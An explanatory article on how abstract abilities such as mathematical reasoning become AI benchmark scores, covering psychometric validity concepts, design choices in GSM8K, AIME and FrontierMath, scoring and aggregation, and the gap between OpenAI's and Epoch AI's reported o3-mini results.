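# Constructs and criteria in AI benchmarks: how an ability such as "mathematical reasoning" becomes a score

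## What are a construct and a criterion?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a system's answers. Researchers and developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their progress, and they commonly describe a benchmark as a test of a general ability, such as mathematical reasoning or coding. The score is narrower than that, usually the percentage of questions the system answered correctly. Psychologists faced the same gap between an ability and a test score decades before AI benchmarks existed, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement.

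Suppose an AI system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers two claims that someone might make from this result: that the system can also answer the linear algebra questions in a textbook, and that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Both claims go beyond the result. Anyone who doubts the first can give the system the textbook's questions and count the correct answers. Such a count would not settle the second claim, because "mathematical reasoning" is not the name of any particular set of questions.

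Accuracy on the textbook questions is a criterion, which Salaudeen and colleagues define as something directly measurable or observable. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that nobody can measure directly, so evaluators have to infer it from indicators such as problem sets and expert judgement. Four more terms describe the steps between the Olympiad problems and the conclusions someone draws from them.

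| Term | Meaning | Olympiad example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement instrument | A tool for gathering observations or assigning values | A set of Olympiad problems |
| Measurement | The assignment of a value to some property of the system | The system solves 15 of 20 problems, an accuracy of 75% |
| Evaluation | The interpretation of one or more measurements in context | The system is proficient in competition-level algebra |
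| Claim | An assertion, judgement or decision about the system | The system has human-level mathematical reasoning |

An item is a single question or task in the instrument. Operationalisation is the set of choices evaluators make to turn a construct into a criterion, such as which items to include and what to count as a correct answer.

The step from measurement to evaluation is easy to overlook. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems, the score describes only its answers to those 20 problems. To call the system proficient in competition-level algebra, an evaluator also has to decide that 75% is a good result and that the 20 problems represent the rest of competition algebra.

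Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score. This definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association developed with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. By this definition, no test is valid or invalid in itself. The same Olympiad scores may support the claim about the textbook but not the claim about expert reasoning. Evaluators need more evidence the further their claims go beyond what they measured.

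Even the modest claim needs some support. Salaudeen and colleagues find it reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. That seems generous. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020), an economic study of former contestants, lists the contest's four areas as geometry, number theory, algebra and combinatorics, and the rules exclude anyone already enrolled at a university. A system could be very good at all four and still have gaps in its linear algebra. Testing it on problems from the textbook would quickly settle this doubt.

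### Two meanings of "criterion"

The word "criterion" can confuse people who read both psychometrics and recent work on AI. In psychometrics it first meant an outcome outside the test that the tester wants the test to predict. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual procedure, in which the investigator gives people the test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. For example, an employer might use a test of manipulating blocks to select applicants, with job performance as the criterion. The test is useful if its scores predict job performance, even though the employer does not care about skill with blocks itself.

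In the newer usage, a criterion is any directly measurable quantity, whether or not anyone wants to predict it. Salaudeen and colleagues define the word this way, but under the traditional heading of "criterion validity" they return to the old meaning and ask whether scores agree with an established outside standard. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses the old meaning throughout. The word has another use in education, where, according to NCME's *Assessment Glossary*, a "criterion-referenced" interpretation relates a score to a defined domain of performance, for instance by comparing it with a pass mark, rather than ranking test-takers against one another. Calling the outside outcome an "external criterion" and keeping "criterion" alone for the newer, broader meaning would avoid much confusion.

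Olympiad results show how the two meanings of "criterion" differ. Agarwal and Gaule took the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000 and matched their scores, out of a possible 42 points, to their later careers: doctorates, publications, citations, invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and Fields Medals, among the highest honours in mathematics. In the newer sense, the Olympiad score is a criterion because graders just add up the points. In the older sense, the score is the test and the careers are the criterion. So "Olympiad scores are a good criterion of mathematical talent" can mean either that the scores are easy to measure or that they are the outcome by which to judge some other test.

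People who scored more points at the mathematical Olympiad were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and they published more and were cited more. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) extended the comparison to 126 scientific awards and found that about one in 56 gold medallists goes on to win a major prize, against roughly one in 150 silver medallists. This is strong evidence for one interpretation of the score, as a forecast of a young person's career. Data on teenagers cannot show whether an equal score from an AI system forecasts anything similar.

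The external criterion in this research also has a weakness. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer mathematical publications, and received 56% fewer citations, than contestants from high-income countries with the same Olympiad score. Agarwal and Gaule attribute the difference to talented people not getting the chance to do research. If they are right, a publication record reflects opportunity as well as ability, and the Olympiad score might be a better measure of how talented these people were at nineteen than the publication record used to validate it.

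### How psychologists came to need construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl had run into the same difficulty with personality tests. From 1950 to 1954 both served on an American Psychological Association committee that was working out what a publisher should establish about a test before selling it. For a long time testers had commonly defined validity as the correlation between a test and some outside criterion. This works when everybody accepts the criterion, but not for an attribute such as hidden hostility, where the committee's recommendations described the problem as finding any criterion at all.

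In one of their examples, a tester wants to know whether people who count the dots while copying a certain figure are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, yet the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the patient seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter isn't obviously a better sign of rigidity than counting dots, so it is arbitrary to call one the test and the other the standard. The tester could look for a better standard to check the psychiatrist against, then a better one to check that standard against, and so on without end.

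The solution was to stop treating any single measure as the standard. An investigator who believes that no available criterion is fully adequate treats all the measures as fallible signs of a construct, and checks whether the construct would explain the whole pattern of results. In another invented case, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Further studies then find that the test correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results fit the anxiety interpretation but not the ambition one.

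Cronbach and Meehl called the stated set of relations that makes such reasoning possible a "nomological network". It links constructs to one another and to things people can observe, and a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. A network may be rough at first, and later findings can overturn the measure it started with. For example, early users valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for what was distorting the teachers' view.

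There is a price. People who do not share a network cannot share a validation either. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another who includes repressed hostility: evidence that persuades one of them that a test measures aggressiveness persuades the other that it does not. "Mathematical reasoning" invites the same trouble if one evaluator means by it the ability to reach correct answers and another the ability to write proofs. Salaudeen and colleagues regard an explicit network for the constructs of AI evaluation as vital and report that it is still missing. (Whether a construct must also be something real inside the test-taker is a further question, on which theorists of measurement disagree.)

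### The forms of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues sort the evidence for an interpretation into five forms of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that all such evidence should be treated as aspects of construct validity, since every use of a score depends on what the score means. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the forms separate because, if Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts accuracy on college linear algebra, people can use it for that purpose without first agreeing on what construct it measures.

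Content validity depends on how well a test's questions cover what the test is meant to measure. Someone measuring accuracy on a linear algebra textbook can list the chapters and sample questions from each. No comparable list exists for mathematical reasoning. A set of Olympiad problems, drawn from four areas, leaves out calculus and statistics, and experts usually have to judge how much such an omission matters.

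Criterion validity still refers to agreement with an external criterion, despite the newer usage. Psychometricians call it predictive when the criterion is measured later, as when Olympiad results are compared with mathematicians' later publications, and concurrent when both measurements happen at about the same time. For example, a teacher who hopes to replace a written algebra exam with a multiple-choice one would want to see that students who do well on one also do well on the other.

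Salaudeen and colleagues divide construct validity into three parts. The structural part is about how results on the items relate to one another. If algebraic and geometric skill are partly separate components of mathematical reasoning, then a system's result on one algebra item should predict its results on other algebra items better than it predicts its results in geometry. Cronbach and Meehl warn that strong correlations among all the items of a test support an interpretation only if the theory of the construct leads one to expect them. Testers sometimes treat such correlations as a good sign in themselves.

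Evaluators look outside the test for the other two parts, convergent and discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same or a closely related construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of different constructs. The Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates both with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. If both measure mathematical reasoning, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. If mathematical reasoning is also distinct from commonsense knowledge, GSM8K scores should correlate more strongly with MATH scores than with scores on a commonsense benchmark. A weak correlation between two tests meant to measure the same construct is hard to explain, however. Cronbach and Meehl point out that either test may be flawed, or the assumption that there is one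 construct for both to measure may be wrong.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds under other conditions. It has no particular connection to external criteria. For example, a system that solves a set of algebra problems in one format may fail to solve them when an evaluator rewords them or changes the notation.

Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the score. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether emphasizing Olympiad problems might lead AI developers to neglect other reasoning skills. This is the most disputed of the five, because a test can have bad effects and still measure what its makers say it measures. Messick answered that when harm comes from a defect in the measurement, such as a missing part of the construct, the defect counts against validity, but harm that follows from an accurate measurement is a problem of social policy.

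### Two ways to miss the construct

Messick also named the two basic ways a score can fail as a measure of a construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick held that both occur in every assessment.

Agarwal and Gaule give an example of underrepresentation when they explain why Olympiad scores might have failed to predict research. Mathematicians form concepts and propose hypotheses as well as solve problems. An Olympiad contestant works on a problem known to have a solution, has very little time, and cannot consult the literature or colleagues. Using an Olympiad score to measure research ability therefore leaves out several parts of that ability. Adding more Olympiad problems would not help, because they would leave out the same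 parts.

Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. In a mathematics test with wordy questions, some people fail because they misread the questions, so their scores understate their mathematical ability. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant difficulty. The opposite, construct-irrelevant easiness, occurs when a clue in the format reveals the answer or when the test-taker already knows the material, as an AI system may if the problems and their solutions were in its training data. Both effects are systematic, so a stable score doesn't rule them out. A system that has memorised the answers, for example, will get the same inflated score every time.

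Correlations with other measures can sometimes put rough bounds on how much of the variation in test scores reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, whose scores correlate at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, here 0.40² = 0.16. At least 16% of the reliable differences between people's creativity scores therefore come from something other than creativity, leaving at most 84% that can reflect it. If the same test correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 0.60² = 0.36 gives a lower estimate of 36%. They call this lower figure tentative because the two measures may also share something other than creativity. Further studies would have to narrow the range.

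What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct the evaluator has in mind. Messick notes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge. Yet the American mathematics teachers' standards of 1989 made it part of a broader construct called "mathematical power". It also depends on the claim the scores are used to support. If wordy questions lower poor readers' scores, those scores are misleading measures of mathematical knowledge. But if the aim is to predict success in a course that requires a lot of reading, the effect of reading skill is legitimate, and removing it might well make the prediction worse.

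## How does an ability such as mathematical reasoning become a percentage?

An evaluator building a mathematics benchmark first needs a working definition of mathematical ability, which determines, for example, whether reading skill belongs in the score. The evaluator then chooses what mathematics to cover, which questions to use, what form the answers should take, the test conditions, the scoring rule and how to average the results. Each of these choices changes what the final percentage means.

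Three tests show how far the choices can differ. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, OpenAI's set of about 8,500 school word problems. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) for strong secondary-school students, and AI developers have reused its questions as a benchmark. FrontierMath, built by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the current version, which has 338 problems after a round of corrections in June 2026.

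| Choice | GSM8K | AIME (rules for students) | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Arithmetic in two to eight steps | School mathematics without calculus | Most branches of modern mathematics |
| Answer | A number at the end of a written solution | A whole number from 0 to 999 | The output of a short program, often a whole number or formula |
| Conditions | A calculator, in the original tests | 15 questions in three hours, no calculator | Freedom to run Python code, within a length limit |
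| Scoring | Final answer right or wrong | Final answer right or wrong | Final answer right or wrong |

### From a broad idea to a definition

In 2001 the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out four levels of measurement for concepts that people understand in different ways. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply a version of this scheme to AI. The first level, the background concept, is everything people mean by a term. For mathematical reasoning, that might include getting sums right, proving theorems and seeing which questions are worth asking. The second, the systematised concept, is an explicit definition that selects some of these meanings and names the observable signs, or indicators, that will count as evidence. The third is the measurement instrument, such as a set of marking rules for the indicators, and the fourth is the measurements it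 produces.

The second level requires a choice because people want measurements for different purposes. In an example from Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, a software engineer wants to know how accurate a model's mathematics will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare the model with human thinking. Suppose the application is a homework tutor. The engineer might define mathematical reasoning as solving arithmetic word problems by valid steps, with two indicators: whether the final answer is right, and whether each step is valid. The definition also has to state how the indicators combine, for instance that a solution counts only if it passes on both. Teachers could dispute all of this without reading a line of code, which is one of the main reasons Wallach and colleagues give for keeping the definition separate from the instrument. (They use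 the word "operationalisation" more narrowly, for the step from definition to instrument alone.)

They complain that AI evaluators often seem to jump from the first level to the third. The paper introducing MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, starts from "problem-solving abilities", and the FrontierMath paper starts from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Wallach and colleagues grant that descriptions of such benchmarks usually contain some light systematisation, since a reader can tell that the indicator is, say, the accuracy of the answers. But the descriptions don't give a full definition that connects the indicator to the ability. If a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another, it is hard to know whether "reasoning" means different things in the two benchmarks or one of them is a poor test.

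In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) say that GSM8K defines its scope clearly. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but doubt that the result extends to logical reasoning in general. Even on grade-school questions, the score mixes two skills. Cobbe and colleagues, who created GSM8K, say the main difficulty lies in both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps, and a single percentage cannot show whether a model misreads questions or reasons badly.

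### Choosing the mathematics and the questions

In a typical GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 48 + 24 = 72. No problem requires more than early algebra, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. FrontierMath ranges from number theory to category theory, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. GSM8K's narrower content leaves out most of mathematics, but it makes the score easier to interpret. A model that scores 30% on FrontierMath may have solved 30% of the problems in every branch, or nearly all of them in a few branches and none elsewhere.

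Evaluators then have to find questions. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement*, argue that evaluators should define the concept and also specify the amount they are measuring (an average, for example), the instances they examine and the population from which those instances come. In one example, the population is a Korean university entrance exam in mathematics and the instances are questions from it. A linear algebra textbook is just as convenient a population, since evaluators can use a random sample of its exercises to make an estimate for the whole book.

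No complete list of school word problems exists to sample from. Contractors wrote the GSM8K problems, sometimes starting from suggestions generated by an earlier OpenAI model, and the team compared the problems with one another to discourage repeated templates. Other contractors then solved every problem, and the team repaired or discarded any whose new answer differed from the original. In a second check on a smaller subset, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreements. This work improved the questions but didn't make them a random sample of school word problems, so anyone generalising from GSM8K to them all has to argue that the contractors' problems resemble the rest.

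A benchmark built from a borrowed exam keeps choices that the exam's writers made for other reasons. The AIME, for example, bans calculators, according to the MAA's *AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Competitions)*, a web page last updated in 2002. Bean and colleagues point out that people writing a calculator-free exam choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so success on AIME questions would not predict success on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers. Simple numbers are a sensible choice for students, because the exam is meant to test ideas rather than long multiplication.

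Some makers also select questions by difficulty. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) draws on university exams, a student contest and textbooks, but excludes problems as probably too easy if model-generated proofs for them were consistently judged correct. This leaves more room to tell strong models apart. It also means that a model scoring 40% on the remaining problems would probably solve more than 40% of the problems in the original sources.

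### Answers that a program can check

The response format affects the score even when the questions stay the same. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions in a test and guesses blindly on the rest. If each question has four options, it will on average guess a quarter of the remaining 40% correctly, so its expected score is 60% + 10% = 70%. A model that knows a fraction *p* of the answers and guesses among *k* options has an expected score of *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. The AIME format has 1,000 possible answers, which lowers the expected score to 60.04%. But real guesses are rarely blind. If the model can rule out two of the four options, it gets half of its guesses right on average, and its expected score rises to 80%.

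Removing the multiple-choice options reduces guessing but makes marking harder, especially if the answer is a proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes expert marking as the gold standard for proofs, but too slow and costly for large-scale research. A program can mark a whole-number answer immediately, so benchmark makers have a strong reason to prefer questions that end in a number or a formula, even though much of mathematics doesn't lead to that kind of answer.

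Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025), in *RealMath*, give some idea of how much this preference excludes. They built a benchmark from recent research papers, with questions that a program could mark. In one batch of 3,922 papers they found 14,747 theorems. They used a language model to select those with a single exact answer, and it kept 407, fewer than 3%. After they turned these into questions and removed the trivial ones, 280 remained.

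One theorem that passed states that the number of permutations of a certain kind is *n*²/4 + 1 when *n* is even, which is easy to turn into a question about how many there are. As an example of what to reject, the instructions to the language model gave a famous theorem about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It states that the points of a graph can be split into two groups, with no line inside either group, exactly when every closed loop in the graph has an even number of lines. This theorem offers no number to ask for. Zhang and colleagues also excluded inequalities. If a paper proves that some quantity is always below 1/2 and a model answers that it is below 1, the model's answer is correct but weaker, and checking whether the two answers are equal would not reveal that. They also left out theorems that are interesting only for their proofs.

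The 3% figure probably underestimates how much mathematics a computer could check. The language model was instructed to reject anything ambiguous, and requiring one exact answer is stricter than automatic marking needs to be. For example, a program can check whether a proposed solution satisfies an equation even if the equation has many solutions. But Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a separate collection of unsolved problems, also acknowledges that most new results are prose proofs that are difficult to verify. The results a program can verify generally involve constructing a precisely specified object.

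This kind of selection favours some fields over others. Number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) each supplied more than 20% of the RealMath questions drawn from mathematics papers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to such fields having a larger share of theorems with fixed answers, and partly to how many papers there are and how many theorems each contains. The mix of fields can affect comparisons between models. In their tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in machine learning and optimisation, the two fields where OpenAI's o3 did worst. More questions from those fields would have narrowed o3's overall lead.

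FrontierMath's organisers tried to keep its problems hard despite the restriction. *FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024), a blog post by someone who marks proofs at the International Mathematical Olympiad, explains the approach. Many Olympiad problems have no "answer", and when there is one, it is often easy to guess but hard to prove. Students work with pencil and paper, so their problems cannot demand much computation. An AI system can write and run code, so a problem can require a number that is very hard to find without understanding the mathematics. In effect, implementing an algorithm replaces writing a proof. vEnhance calls this an imperfect replacement but reports that the organisers were ruthless about rejecting guessable problems.

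*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 post by a former Olympiad medallist, is more sceptical. The medallist had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make creative ones. The post argues that the main idea in AIME problems is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the hard part is calculating correctly in the time available. Its author suspected that many FrontierMath problems were similar, but could not see the private ones. Someone who had written problems for the benchmark replied that they varied greatly in how guessable they were. If so, the percentage depends partly on how many guessable problems the benchmark includes.

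Automatic marking can also restrict how a model expresses an answer. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark that forbids infinite series, limits and numerical approximations when the task calls for a closed-form expression, so a correct infinite series would get no credit. *AdvancedMathBench* instead excludes questions that can be marked from the answer alone and consists of 245 proof problems. Even a test made up entirely of proofs covers only part of mathematics. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues set ten questions from their own research. They note that mathematicians also develop new theories and choose which questions to study, neither of which the ten questions test.

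### Test conditions

Students taking the AIME have an average of twelve minutes per question. An AI system has no natural time limit or set of tools, so evaluators must decide which tools it may use, how much it may write and how many attempts it gets.

The models that Cobbe and colleagues tested often made arithmetic mistakes, so the researchers trained them to mark their calculations in a special notation and had a calculator fill in the results. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of language models, used the same problems but left the models to do the arithmetic. Its scores therefore also reflect whether a model can do the calculations, whereas scores obtained with the calculator mainly reflect whether it can work out which calculations to do. To avoid this difference, Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model give an expression, such as 48 + 48/2,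 and having the scoring program evaluate it.

Writing out the solution affects the score even more. One of OpenAI's smaller models solved 20.6% of the GSM8K problems when it was trained to write out a solution before the answer, and 5.2% when it was trained to give the answer directly.

The number of attempts allowed can change a score greatly. Cobbe and colleagues define "test@100" as the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a certain problem on each independent attempt has about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100. One success shows that the model can produce the right answer, but a user who didn't already know the answer would still have to find it among the wrong ones. Cobbe and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a verifier, to choose the most promising of 100 solutions. With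 the verifier, a model slightly outscored another almost thirty times its size that answered only once.

For FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets models run Python code and limits each attempt to 1,000,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Such test conditions explain some differences between published scores. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported 32% for its model o3-mini in early 2025, while Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said that OpenAI had given the model far more time to reason than ordinary users got. The two organisations may also have used different subsets of the problems, so test conditions may not account for the whole gap.

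### The scoring rule

All three tests give credit only for the final answer. This makes scoring easy and avoids disputes between markers, but it ignores the rest of the model's solution. A solution with one slip in the last line gets zero, the same as one that is wrong throughout. Conversely, Cobbe and colleagues observed that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, and these also get credit. On FrontierMath, a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so guessing cannot lower a model's score.

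Even checking a final answer takes some care. A program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of such errors, reports an audit that tested four set-ups of widely used checking software on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest set-up accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The auditors produced these variants to test the software, so the figures do not show how often it rejects correct answers in ordinary use, where error rates seem lower. On mathematics questions, checkers that follow fixed rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones. The way the software extracts the answer from the model's text can by itself shift scores on MATH by up to 10 percentage points.

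### One number from many answers

The last step is to combine the results. In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model 200 exercises from a linear algebra textbook, 120 computations and 80 proofs. The model gets 114 computations and 48 proofs right. The evaluator could report any of four scores.

| What the evaluator reports | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Computations only | 114 ÷ 120 | 95% |
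| Proofs only | 48 ÷ 80 | 60% |
| All exercises | 162 ÷ 200 | 81% |
| Computations and proofs, weighted equally | (95% + 60%) ÷ 2 | 77.5% |

All four are correct, and someone could describe any of them as the model's score in linear algebra. An evaluator without the money for expert markers would probably drop the proofs and report 95%. Computations have a weight of 60% in the 81% score only because the textbook contains more of them. If it had 80 computations and 120 proofs, the same success rates would give an overall score of 74%.

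The weights can also determine which of two models scores higher. Suppose a second model gets 102 computations right (85%) and 58 proofs (72.5%). Over all 200 exercises it scores 80%, so the first model leads by one point. If computations and proofs are weighted equally, the second model leads by 78.75% to 77.5%.

An evaluator can choose weights to suit a purpose. To select students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, a nine-hour proof exam, the MAA adds 20 times a student's AIME score to their score on an easier contest, the AMC 12. The 15 AIME questions are then worth up to 300 points and the AMC 12 up to 150, so the harder test can count for twice as much. A benchmark that reports the plain percentage of correct answers also weights each kind of question, by how many its makers collected. Branford and Kraft cite experiments in which such averages hid weaknesses in areas with few questions.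 If the invented textbook set had contained 190 computations and 10 proofs, a model could have failed every proof and still scored 95%.

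## Which claims can a benchmark score support?

Most people who see a benchmark score had no part in designing the benchmark. They must decide what to conclude about the system from a percentage and perhaps a short description of the questions. Salaudeen and colleagues propose a procedure for this decision. An evaluator can use it to plan tests for a particular claim, or a reader can start from an existing score and look for claims it supports. They see a practical advantage in starting from the score, because nobody can build a new benchmark for every claim, and a score that is poor evidence of general reasoning may still be good evidence of something narrower.

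The procedure consists of three questions. Is the claim about a criterion, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning? Did the evaluator measure that same thing? If not, does the measurement support the claim directly, or only through an intermediate construct?

Any claim based on a benchmark score needs evidence that the test covers the relevant material (content validity) and that the result holds under the conditions the claim is about (external validity). The table lists the additional evidence some claims need.

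| Claim based on Olympiad accuracy | Type of inference | Additional evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system will do equally well on new Olympiad problems | From a criterion to the same criterion | None |
| The system can answer the questions in a linear algebra textbook | From one criterion directly to another | Olympiad accuracy predicts textbook accuracy |
| The system reasons well about mathematics, so it can answer the textbook questions | From a criterion to a construct, and from there to another criterion | Olympiad accuracy measures mathematical reasoning, and such reasoning leads to correct textbook answers |
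| The system reasons well about mathematics | From a criterion to a construct | Olympiad accuracy measures mathematical reasoning and not something else |

### From Olympiad problems to new Olympiad problems

Suppose again that a system solves 15 of 20 Olympiad problems, and someone claims that it will solve about 75% of new ones. This claim is about the performance the evaluator measured, so assessing it doesn't require a theory of mathematical ability. But if most of the 20 problems were about geometry, they are weak evidence about combinatorics. And if the system could run code during the test, it may do worse for users who don't let it run code.

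Twenty problems are also too few to estimate accuracy precisely. Even if they were a random sample from a large collection, a standard 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy on the full collection would run from about 53% to 89%.

Accuracy on old problems and accuracy on new ones are also different criteria. Solutions to past Olympiad problems are public, so a system may have learned them in training. The evaluator would then have measured accuracy on familiar problems, while the claim is about unfamiliar ones. Evaluators can avoid this by testing the system on the next Olympiad as soon as the problems appear, although one year's contest has only six problems.

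### From the Olympiad to a textbook

An evaluator can test a system directly on the textbook questions, but some claims are about tests that don't exist yet, such as next year's exam. To support those claims, the evaluator needs evidence that scores on one test predict scores on the other, which means finding systems with scores on both.

In an invented example, three systems score 30%, 50% and 70% on Olympiad problems, and 55%, 70% and 85% on textbook problems. Each additional 10 points on the Olympiad problems goes with an additional 7.5 points on the textbook problems. If this pattern continues, a system that scores 75% on the Olympiad problems should score about 89% on the textbook problems. A real study would need many more systems, and their scores would not fall exactly on a line.

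Salaudeen and colleagues list several ways such a study can go wrong. If all the systems have nearly the same Olympiad score, there is too little variation to reveal a relationship. The textbook scores may also be a poor standard, because they leave out part of what matters, such as proofs, or are affected by something irrelevant, such as a checker that rejects correct answers in an unusual format. The prediction also assumes that the new system resembles the earlier ones. If its developer trained it heavily on Olympiad problems and hardly at all on linear algebra, the line will probably overestimate its textbook score.

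Without any textbook scores, the evaluator has to rely on a construct, arguing that the Olympiad result shows mathematical reasoning and that mathematical reasoning produces correct textbook answers. Each step adds uncertainty. Suppose mathematical reasoning correlates at 0.8 with Olympiad accuracy and at 0.7 with textbook accuracy, and the two tests have nothing else in common. The correlation between the tests is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so they share only about 31% of their variance (0.56²). Two strong correlations therefore support only a moderate prediction. In practice, the evaluator would also have to estimate both correlations without being able to observe mathematical reasoning.

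### A prediction that went wrong

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. The next day, a former Olympiad medallist asked Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, what to make of the result. Both were shocked, and Glazer expected o3 to "crush the IMO" (the International Mathematical Olympiad) with an easy gold medal. The medallist later warned against reading much into FrontierMath scores.

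This was an inference from one criterion to another, since FrontierMath scores only final answers, while Olympiad markers grade proofs. The inference seemed reasonable because FrontierMath problems are hard even for specialists. But no earlier model had come close to this FrontierMath score, so there was no record of how models that scored this high did at the Olympiad.

The medallist could not yet use o3, but in early 2025 tried the smaller o3-mini, which scored 32% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's test but 11% in Epoch AI's. As far as the medallist could tell, o3-mini could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. On problems from a Hungarian contest for secondary-school students, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader would. One of these problems asks whether a grasshopper can jump among the positive whole numbers so that it lands on each number exactly once and makes exactly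 one jump of each positive whole-number length. The model kept getting even the yes-or-no answer wrong, though a mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath called the problem easy and very standard. A problem's difficulty for people was therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for the model.

These trials do not show whether Glazer was right about o3, because the medallist tested a different model, through the ordinary chat interface and with at most a few attempts per problem. Glazer later read o3-mini's written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring run. It was extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that level of performance from o3-mini, let alone performance that would easily solve Olympiad problems.

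Anyone who used the announced score to predict the public model's performance was therefore assuming that it would carry over from OpenAI's test conditions to ordinary ones and from final answers to proofs. The drop from 32% to 11% suggests that the change of conditions was enough to make the prediction wrong. The effect of moving from answers to proofs is harder to judge, because the medallist could not try OpenAI's set-up on Olympiad problems.

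The medallist suspected that it mattered a lot. In OpenAI's test, o3-mini had solved 28% of the hardest group of FrontierMath problems, close to its overall 32%. If a model does almost as well on research-level problems as on easier ones, perhaps some problems at every level need no new idea. But when Epoch AI ran o3-mini at a lower reasoning setting, the model did much better on the easiest group. The pattern in OpenAI's results may also have come from the test conditions.

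Outsiders also had reason to be cautious because OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI also has the solutions, except those for a set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising at the time of the statement. This does not mean that OpenAI trained its models on the solutions, but a score on problems whose solutions no developer has would better predict how a model will do on new mathematics.

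In July 2025, newer models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems. Glazer was right to expect fast progress, but these scores came from different models, so they do not show that a FrontierMath score of 25% was good evidence about o3.

### From the Olympiad to mathematical reasoning

A claim about mathematical reasoning is harder to check than either prediction, because no single later test can settle it. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for evidence of all five forms of validity, above all construct validity. For example, systems with high scores should also do well when experts assess their reasoning in other ways, and the scores should not merely reflect memorisation or fluent writing. Evaluators will find such evidence hard to judge without an agreed nomological network.

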